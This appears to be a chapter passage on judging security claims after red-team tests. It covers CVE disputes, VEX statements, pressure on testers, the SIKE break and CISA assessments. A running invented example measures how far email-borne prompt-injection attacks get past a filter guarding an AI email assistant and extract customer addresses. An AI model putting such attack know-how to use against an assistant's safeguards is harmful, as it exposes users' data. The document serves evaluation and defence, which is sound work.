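For example, daniel.haxx.se's *a CVE dispute* describes a bug in curl, a widely used program for transferring data. In one unusual case, curl accepted a website's security certificate for a name that the certificate didn't cover. The project fixed the bug on 8 December 2025. Nobody needed another experiment to show that the bug existed, but the project went on discussing whether a fault that almost nobody would ever encounter deserved a CVE number.

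The CVE Program (2022) set out a procedure for such disputes. The objector gives written reasons to the authority responsible for the record, which has three business days to acknowledge them and normally another five to decide. The objector can then appeal through two higher levels to a Council of Roots, whose decisions are final. If the objection is valid but the authority won't change the record, another authority marks it "disputed" and adds the reasons. VulDB's *CNA Rules* lists a second version of the policy, in force since July 2025.

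Few records end up with this mark. runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026), a count by Tod Beardsley, who sits on the CVE Board, covers three years:

| Year in the record's number | All records | Marked "disputed" in January 2026 | Withdrawn after a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 31,103 | 126 | 17 |
| 2024 | 38,912 | 105 | 82 |
| 2025 | 40,480 | 120 | 18 |

The program withdrew 12% of the records in the last two columns for 2023, 44% for 2024 and 13% for 2025. These figures don't include disputes that ended with the mark removed and the record kept.

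It's hard to tell from these figures whether the procedure works well. Beardsley suggests that most records may be sound, or that disputing one may be so much trouble that few people bother. A report described by SecurityBrief US supports the second explanation, since it found that maintainers often fix a questionable bug rather than contest it. A red team's client might likewise replace a sound filter because arguing would take longer.

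The mark lets people record a disagreement without deleting the claim or pretending to have settled it, as an "undecided" ruling is meant to do. But it can stay on a record indefinitely, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Records States and Tags*, and the minutes of one CVE Board meeting acknowledge problems with permanently disputed records. Art (2017), in a message to the board, had proposed that every dispute name the objector and give a short reason, such as "crash only, no evidence of security impact". An undecided ruling should include both, and the test that would settle the matter.

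Software makers can also issue "not affected" statements. These use a format called VEX, which CISA's *Minimum Requirements for VEX* (2023) describes as a way to state whether a known vulnerability affects a product. (CISA is the US government's cybersecurity agency.) The possible answers are "affected", "not affected", "fixed" and "under investigation". CISA's *VEX Status Justification* (2022) lists five reasons for "not affected":

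- The product doesn't contain the vulnerable component.
- It contains the component but not the vulnerable code.
- The vulnerable code never runs.
- An attacker can't control the vulnerable code.
- The product already has protections that stop the attack.

In an example from CISA's *VEX Use Cases* (2022), a company states that version 4.2 of its product is not affected by a famous flaw in Log4j, a logging tool, because the company removed the vulnerable code before shipping. Each statement applies to one version and one vulnerability. Customers who have version 4.2 can check the stated reason by looking for the code. The last two reasons on the list are harder to verify because they are claims about what attackers can do, which inspection alone may not settle.

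The 2022 text made the reason optional and warned that a maker's entry is only an assertion. A red team should require a reason from anyone who says an attack doesn't apply, and ask for evidence. If the seller says the filter is "not affected" by a published attack, the company needs to know whether the filter lacks the targeted feature or the seller merely expects to block the attack.

### Who decides

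The people who know a system best usually have a stake in the ruling. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who carried out, managed or studied red-teaming of generative AI. Two of them worked as outsourced testers and described pressure to let the defenders win. One said that his boss began hinting at this by the fifth day of a test, because it would avoid trouble later. The other had helped break into the system behind a weather-prediction product, where his team could pause the sensors. He said that the leaders were furious, ordered the team to stop, and "want the blue team to win". (The blue team is the defenders.)

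Timing partly explains the pressure. Eleven participants said that red-teaming came after developers had built the software, and four said it sometimes came just before release, when a serious finding means expensive changes and a delay. Being outnumbered can add to the pressure, as in one government project where six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers.

These accounts come from a small group of participants. Many had less than a year's experience, and the researchers found some of them through other participants. The interviews show that this kind of pressure exists, but not how common it is or how often it changes a verdict, and the managers might describe the events differently. Red teams may also have reasons to favour the opposite verdict, since a broken defence makes a better paper or sales pitch than one that held.

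Using outsiders is not enough, because both of the testers who described pressure to let the defenders win were outsiders. It matters more who pays the judge, who can narrow the judge's task, and who sees the report first. Janssen's proposal addresses these questions. An independent committee of the board commissions the work, and managers may correct factual errors but not soften or delete findings. The team reports any refusal of access and has no financial interest in whether the project continues. The rules seem sensible, but Janssen acknowledges that nobody has yet tested them in practice.

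Insiders know which settings the product uses, which logs exist and which part of the system probably stopped an attack. An outside judge without that knowledge may depend on whatever the seller's engineers choose to explain. But familiarity can also narrow insiders' thinking. One participant told Ren and colleagues that testers who know how the developers trained a model tend to look for faults along the same lines and become less creative. Another said a manager had told testers not to bother with attacks published online, since the engineers would already have dealt with them. A team that followed that advice would not have tested claim (a).

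In the CVE procedure, the authority closest to the software decides first, and people further away hear appeals. The CVE Board discussed a case in which one authority challenged a software maker's handling of a researcher's report. The challenger published a CVE record after discussing the dispute with the maker through a higher authority. The maker's knowledge was available from the start, but the maker didn't make the final decision.

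For the mail filter, the company could ask the seller and the red team to choose an outside judge together, and it could pay the judge in advance so that the fee doesn't depend on the ruling. Engineers from both sides would answer the judge's questions in writing and check the draft ruling for factual errors. If the company can't afford this, it could ask a technically competent employee who doesn't report to whoever bought the filter. For a very technical dispute, competence may have to take priority over independence. Few people of any affiliation could have judged Chen's quantum algorithm, and specialists found the error in it.

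### The rulings on the mail filter

Suppose the company follows this procedure. The two sides agree to use the last section's 95% upper bounds for error rates, and to treat a difference as real only if chance would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. The red team gets 20 goals, each the address of a different fictional customer, and up to 100 emails per goal. The results below are invented.

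| Claim | Result | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| (a) The filter lets through under 1% of published attack strings | 3 of 500 got through (0.6%; upper bound about 1.5%) | Undecided |
| (b) The filter stops an attacker who knows how it works and has 100 tries | The automatic judge counted 14 of 20 goals as achieved; people confirmed 12 | Refuted |
| (c) Attackers compromise the assistant less often with the filter | 12 of 20 goals achieved with the filter, 17 of 20 without | Undecided |
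| (d) The filter does the work, and the model does not | Nobody counted the filter's blocks and the model's refusals separately | Untested |
| (e) The filter blocks under 1% of honest mail | It blocked 4 of 1,000 messages (0.4%; upper bound about 0.9%) | Supported |
| (f) No filter of this kind can work | One filter failed | Undecided |

Claim (b) is the easiest to rule on because one confirmed success would have been enough. Excluding the two false successes lowers the reported rate from 70% to 60% but doesn't change the ruling.

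For (a), the measured rate is below 1%, but a true rate of 1.5% could plausibly have produced the same result. This assumes that the 500 strings were a random sample from a longer list. If they were the whole list, the measured rate would be the true rate, and the judge could rule the claim supported for that list. If they were a sample, the seller could ask for a new test. A test of 773 fresh strings would support the claim if no more than three got through, but a filter with a true rate of 0.6% would pass it only about a third of the time. Testing 3,000 strings and allowing up to 20 through would raise that chance to nearly three-quarters.

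The ruling on (e) is close. Some statisticians would use a two-sided 95% interval, which allows only a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end. That would put the upper limit at 1.02%, and the judge would have to rule the claim undecided. If the two sides had chosen the method after the test, each could have picked the one that favoured it. The ruling applies only to mail like the 1,000 messages in the sample.

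For (c), the judge used Fisher's exact test to calculate how often chance would produce a difference this large if the filter had no effect. The result was about 16%, well above the agreed 5%. The red team pursued the same 20 goals in both conditions, so the judge could also compare the results goal by goal. In the best case for the seller, the filter stopped the red team from reaching five goals and helped it reach none, and chance would produce a split that uneven about 6% of the time.

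The filter may still help, because the drop from 85% to 60% is large and the sample is small. The results are consistent with anything from a slight increase in the attackers' success rate to a cut of nearly 50 percentage points. If the true rates are 85% and 60%, the red team would need nearly 60 separate goals in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

The company doesn't have to wait for that test to act. Since (b) is refuted, it shouldn't give the assistant access to real addresses on the assumption that the filter will protect them. But the filter blocks little legitimate mail and may well stop some attacks, so the company could reasonably leave it on while limiting what the assistant can reach.

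Claim (d) may take little work to investigate. If the filter's log still exists, someone can match it against the assistant's replies and count how many emails the filter stopped and how many the assistant stopped. The company would still need a clear result on (c) to learn whether the assistant would be less safe without the filter.

The red team may be unhappy about (f) because it has just beaten the filter on 12 goals. That success is relevant evidence, so calling (f) "untested" would be unfair, but a different filter might stop the same attacks. To settle (f), the team would need to give a general argument or reword the claim so that it can be tested.

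Suppose the red team also reports that anyone with an administrator's account can read every address without sending any email. This is outside the stated scope, because all the seller's claims concern attacks by email. The judge shouldn't count it against the filter, but should tell the company the same day, since the weakness may be more urgent than anything in dispute.

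## Conceding a defeat, or withdrawing one

Now that the judge has ruled against claim (b), the seller has to tell its other customers. A useful notice answers five questions:

1. Which claim failed? Version 2.3 of the filter doesn't stop an attacker who knows how it works and can send 100 emails.
2. Under which conditions? The red team worked from outside, couldn't see the filter's scores, and obtained 12 of 20 addresses.
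3. What does the seller withdraw? It withdraws the promise that version 2.3 stops informed attackers.
4. What still stands, and on what evidence? The filter blocked only 4 of 1,000 honest messages, so claim (e) is unaffected.
5. What should users do now? They should leave the filter on, but stop relying on it to protect real addresses.

A seller can also concede too much. If it announced that the filter was useless, customers might switch it off, even though the ruling on (c) did not settle whether the filter helps.

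### The defeat of SIKE

SIKE was a method for two computers to agree on a secret key over an open line, even if an eavesdropper had a quantum computer. By July 2022 its core, a protocol called SIDH, had survived about a decade of scrutiny, and NIST had advanced SIKE to the fourth round of its selection process.

SIDH uses elliptic curves, whose points can be added together, and isogenies, which are maps from one such curve to another that preserve this addition. A starting curve *E* and some points on it are public. Alice chooses a secret isogeny φ from *E* to a new curve *E*′ and publishes *E*′. Bob does the same with his own secret isogeny. To combine the two secrets into a shared key, each needs to know where the other's map sends certain agreed points, so Alice also publishes φ(*P*) and φ(*Q*) for two of these points, *P* and *Q*.

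Finding φ may be easier with the extra points than from the two curves alone, but for years nobody knew how to use the points against SIKE. Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven found a way to recover the secret in small pieces. They guess one piece, use the published points to check the guess, and move on to the next. According to the paper's summary, which Schneier (2022) quotes in *SIKE Broken*, the attack relies on these points.

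Doge Protocol (2022), in *Key recovery attack on SIDH*, a thread on the mailing list for NIST's project, passed on the running times on a single processor core:

| Version of SIKE | NIST security level it aimed at | Time to recover the key |
|---|---|---|
| SIKEp434 | 1 | 62 minutes |
| SIKEp503 | 2 | 2 hours 19 minutes |
| SIKEp610 | 3 | 8 hours 15 minutes |
| SIKEp751 | 5 | 20 hours 37 minutes |

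Level 1 is supposed to be about as hard to break as guessing a 128-bit key, and level 5 as hard as guessing a 256-bit key, which takes roughly 10³⁸ times as much work. The attack took only 20 times as long on level 5 as on level 1, so it would have been wrong to concede only the smallest version and recommend a larger one.

The designers didn't attempt that. Castryck told Communications of the ACM that he and Decru informed the SIKE team on 22 July and posted the paper on 30 July. David Jao, a co-inventor of SIDH, replied to the mailing-list post within 15 minutes and called the result "legitimate, and very impressive". The week's notice presumably helped him answer so definitely. *Implementing the Castryck-Decru SIDH Key Recovery Attack in SageMath* (Pope, 2022) described a separate version of the attack on 8 August, which gave outsiders a second program to check.

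On Microsoft's *Post-Quantum Cryptography Team SIDH / SIKE* page, the designers state that both the SIDH protocol and the SIKE product "are insecure and should not be used". They make no exception for any version and refer readers to their statement to NIST for the reasons. This short notice is adequate because no part of SIKE's security claim survived.

People who had built SIKE's mathematics into a larger product had more to explain. The developers of xx messenger, a messaging app, responded in xx network's *Paper "An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH (preliminary version)" affects xx* on the day the attack paper appeared. They said that the quantum-resistant part of the app's key exchange needed replacing, that the conventional part still worked, and that they would probably switch to another isogeny scheme, CSIDH. That covers nearly all of the five questions. But they told users "your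 messages are safe", which was too strong. Someone who had recorded earlier messages could now remove the quantum-resistant layer and wait for a quantum computer to break the conventional one, which is exactly what users had wanted the extra layer to prevent.

### Why SQIsign survived

SQIsign also uses isogenies, but for digital signatures, which prove who wrote a message. It doesn't publish what the signer's secret map does to a set of agreed points, which is the information Castryck and Decru's attack needs. A signature does describe a map between curves, but one that the signer intends to reveal. In the terms of the last section, their result is therefore outside the scope of SQIsign's security claim. It refutes the claim that SIDH hides the secret map, but it doesn't refute the claim that finding an isogeny between two curves is hard.

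The cryptographer Bernstein (2022) made a similar distinction in September, writing that SIDH and SIKE had collapsed but that CSIDH was "qualitatively different". He also quoted a reviewer of one of his rejected papers, who had thought it "vanishingly unlikely" that attacks on isogeny schemes would improve enough to make those schemes slower than his proposal. The reviewer had been far too confident about a family of schemes, and writing off the whole family because of SIKE would be a similar mistake.

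SQIsign is neither refuted nor approved, and NIST is still evaluating it. NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026), published on 14 May, lists it among nine schemes that advanced after 18 months of evaluation. In their report on that round, Alagic, Bros and colleagues (2026) describe the nine as candidates for potential standardisation, and ExecutiveGov reports that the next round should take about two years. SIKE had also reached a late round before it was broken, so SQIsign could still be broken too.

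### Withdrawing a "broken" verdict

A red team that finds a mistake in its own attack has to answer the same five questions. Suppose that a month after the ruling, the team discovers that its program had been reading the filter's scores through a forgotten test account. Claim (b) concerns attackers who can't see the scores. The notice might read:

"We withdraw our finding that version 2.3 fails claim (b). Our program used the filter's scores to choose its emails, which isn't allowed under the claim, and all 12 successes depended on this. They still show that an attacker who sees the scores can obtain addresses, so we recommend keeping the scores private. We haven't yet tested an attacker who can't see them, so this withdrawal doesn't mean the filter has passed."

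The judge should then change the ruling on (b) from "refuted" to "untested". "Supported" would be wrong, because a faulty attack is no evidence that the filter works. The judge also has to find every other ruling that used the faulty result. Claim (c) compared 12 successes with the filter to 17 without it, and that comparison is no longer valid. Claim (f) loses its only evidence. The rulings on (a) and (e) stay, because they came from separate tests.

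If only five of the 12 successes had used the scores, the other seven would still refute (b), so the team should correct the number and keep the verdict. The corrected report on *Ensemble everything everywhere* similarly raised its estimate of the defence's robust accuracy but still concluded that the defence was weak.

The team should send the withdrawal to everyone who received the original verdict, and keep the original available, clearly marked as withdrawn. A customer who replaced the filter because of the verdict may want to put it back.

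### Repairs and shifting claims

A seller whose product has been defeated can legitimately repair the product, narrow its claim, or do both, if it first concedes that the old claim failed. It shifts the claim if it instead reinterprets the old one and carries on as though nothing had failed, for example by saying that "attackers who know how it works" never included people who had read the manual.

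SIKE had already been legitimately repaired after an earlier attack, in which certain malformed keys made its calculations produce long runs of zeros. This changed the processor's power use and speed enough for a remote attacker to learn something about the secret. According to *HertzBleed*, a thread on the same mailing list, the developers added a check that rejects such keys and reported a slowdown of 5–6%. The researchers behind the attack confirmed that the check worked, but only against that attack. Castryck and Decru didn't need malformed keys, so the check didn't stop their attack.

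A second repair was available in July 2022. The new attack seemed to need detailed knowledge of the starting curve, and an earlier paper had described a variant of SIKE that chose this curve at random. Jao mentioned the variant on the day the attack became public, but said that nobody could confidently claim it would help without more analysis, because "attacks always get better, never worse". Eleven days later, the cryptographer Christopher Peikert told the list about a two-page paper that claimed to break the variant too. He couldn't verify the details but found it plausible. If Jao had announced the variant as a fix, users might have spent those eleven days moving to another insecure scheme.

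For the mail filter, the seller should give the repaired version a new number, say what changed, and state a new claim with all its limits. The red team then reruns the old attack, which takes little time, and also designs a new one for the repaired version, because SABRE's successive releases showed that the old attack alone isn't enough.

The verdict on version 2.3 stays on record because some customers will still be using it. The record also shows how many attempts the seller needed. If each weak version of a filter has a 10% chance of passing the test by luck, and the seller submits seven, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%. A customer who sees only the pass would be badly misled about the filter's strength.

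### Two layers, two verdicts

Many systems have several layers of defence, and a red team may beat some but not others. In August 2026, CISA published an account of two assessments that its red team had carried out at the same time with similar methods. Both organisations, an unnamed provider of government services and an unnamed water utility, had asked for the test.

At the government organisation, the red team took over four workstations and then the domain, the system that controls accounts and permissions. The organisation learned of this only when CISA told it, according to Paganini's *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (2026).

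At the utility, three employees clicked on a malicious link. Starks (2026) reports in *Water sector passes, government sector fails attempts to spot and halt simulated* that the security staff isolated the three workstations after 2, 10 and 20 minutes, which cut the red team off.

If the test had ended there, nobody would have learned how well the rest of the network was protected. CISA continued from an assumed breach, in which utility employees who knew about the test gave the red team unprivileged access to an internal computer, similar to what it would have had if nobody had noticed the phishing. From there the team took control of the whole domain, partly because it found an unencrypted password for an account with excessive permissions. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) adds that the team reached a gateway to the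 utility's control systems but never entered those systems.

| Layer at the utility | What the attacker started with | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting and isolating infected workstations | Phishing emails | Staff isolated all three within 20 minutes | Held against this campaign |
| Permissions and passwords inside the network | An ordinary user's access, which the utility supplied | Full control of the domain | Broken for an attacker with that access |

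News reports that gave a single verdict left out part of the result. Starks writes that the utility foiled the red team's follow-ups, which is true of the gateway but not of the domain. WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026) says that the team eventually gained full control of both networks, but doesn't mention that the utility had let it back in. CISA's test showed that an outsider could get from an email to the domain at the government organisation, but it didn't show this for the utility.

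The good verdict on the utility's staff rests on little data. Catching three intrusions out of three is consistent with missing up to 63% of such intrusions, even if the three were independent, and all three came from one campaign. The containment was also incomplete. Trout's *A Water Utility Caught CISA's Red Team in Two Minutes* says the red team had copied a map of the domain's users, computers and permissions before losing access. (Trout sells access controls and argues that access was the utility's real weakness.) Another route might also have worked better. In CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024), about a different organisation, phishing failed and the red team found another way in.

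The verdict on the internal network is firmer, because eWEEK's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) attributes the compromise to configuration, credentials and permissions. The next attacker will be able to exploit those weaknesses too unless somebody fixes them.

Let *a* be the chance that a phishing campaign gets past the staff, and *b* the chance that an attacker who has got past them takes over the domain. The chance of both is *ab*. If *b* is close to 1, the staff are almost the only defence, and with *a* = 5%, an attacker who runs 20 independent campaigns would take over the domain about 64% of the time. CISA got evidence about *b* by assuming a breach instead of waiting for the staff to make a mistake.

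A tester has to measure *b* on attacks that would get past the outer layer. Suppose the mail filter lets through 10% of attack emails, and the assistant, tested separately on the full set, obeys 10%. If the two failures are unrelated, 1% of attacks succeed. If the same emails get past both, 10% succeed, and the assistant adds no protection beyond the filter's.

### Keeping a defence that a determined attacker can beat

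After losing on (b), the seller may say that the filter is still worth having because it makes attacks more expensive, slows attackers down, or exposes them. Any of these claims could be true, but they are easy to make without evidence, so each needs its own test.

| Weaker claim | Evidence it needs | How it can still be worthless |
|---|---|---|
| It raises the attacker's cost | Money, hours and tries that comparable attackers spend with and without the defence, including those who give up | The attack still costs less than it earns |
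| It slows the attacker | The length of the delay, compared with the time defenders take to respond | Nobody acts in the time gained |
| It exposes the attacker | The share of attacks that staff notice and act on, and the number of false alarms | Real alerts get lost among the false ones |

The argument about cost has weakened as attackers have started using AI agents. In Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems argues that skilled attackers used to be scarce, so they concentrated on valuable targets, whereas agents are cheap enough to examine everybody. Suppose an attack on a florist used to take $200 of a specialist's time, and a filter raised this to $2,000. The attacker would probably go elsewhere. If an agent can do the same work for $2, a filter that also raises the cost tenfold, to $20, may deter no one.

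A delay is useful only if somebody can act during it. Roth says that an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to take an important system offline can take an hour. The utility's staff could isolate a computer without asking permission, so a defence that delayed an attacker by half an hour would have been valuable there, but much less so at an organisation that needs an hour to decide.

An alert doesn't necessarily expose a red team. At the government organisation, software flagged some of the red team's activity, but thousands of false alarms obscured those alerts. Staff dismissed one genuine alert because they couldn't work out who owned the computer. A test of the software alone would have counted these alerts as detections.

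CISA used a better test of exposure in an eight-month assessment of a federal agency in 2023. Its red team began by imitating a sophisticated state attacker and went undetected in that phase (CISA, 2024). After meeting its main objectives, the team used a wider range of tools and imitated less skilled attackers to attract the defenders' attention. A test like this can show which attackers a defence exposes. Some defences may do well, since Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted by Help Net Security, expects today's AI agents to run into decoys and tripwires because they act quickly rather than stealthily. But that is a prediction, and agents may become stealthier.

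Even if the filter passes one of these tests, the company should keep it only if the measured benefit is worth the cost and nobody relies on the claim that failed.

For encryption, the weaker claim is usually worthless, since nobody would use SIKE alone to delay an attacker by an hour. When SIKE is combined with a sound conventional method, as in xx messenger, it does little direct harm, but it no longer provides the protection it was added for.

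### When to reopen a verdict

A team can't retest everything whenever somebody has a doubt, so it should agree in advance on what reopens a ruling. Three kinds of event should be enough:

- A new family of attacks appears. This can overturn a "holds" verdict, but it can't rescue a claim that an older attack has already refuted. The team should first check whether the attack's conditions apply. For SQIsign, an attack that needs SIDH's extra points doesn't qualify, while a fast method for finding isogenies between arbitrary curves would.
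- The system changes. This includes changes outside the product. If the utility stopped letting its staff isolate computers on their own authority, the good verdict on its response to phishing would no longer apply.
- Somebody finds a bug in the test. A bug that let an attack exceed its limits reopens a "broken" verdict, while one that stopped a sound attack from working reopens a "holds" verdict. A scoring error can affect either.

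Anyone asking to reopen a verdict should bring evidence that others can check, such as a working attack, a line of faulty code or a record of the change. A rumour that "someone has a bypass" may justify a phone call but not a new round of tests. If the evidence is good, the judge marks the verdict as reopened and tells users what to do in the meantime. That advice should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. The xx messenger team started planning a replacement on the day the attack appeared, which was sensible because someone could be archiving every message sent in the meantime.

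An administrator may add a permission, or a supplier may update a model, without telling anyone. Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre advises regular penetration tests, according to Help Net Security, and a scheduled retest can catch such changes.
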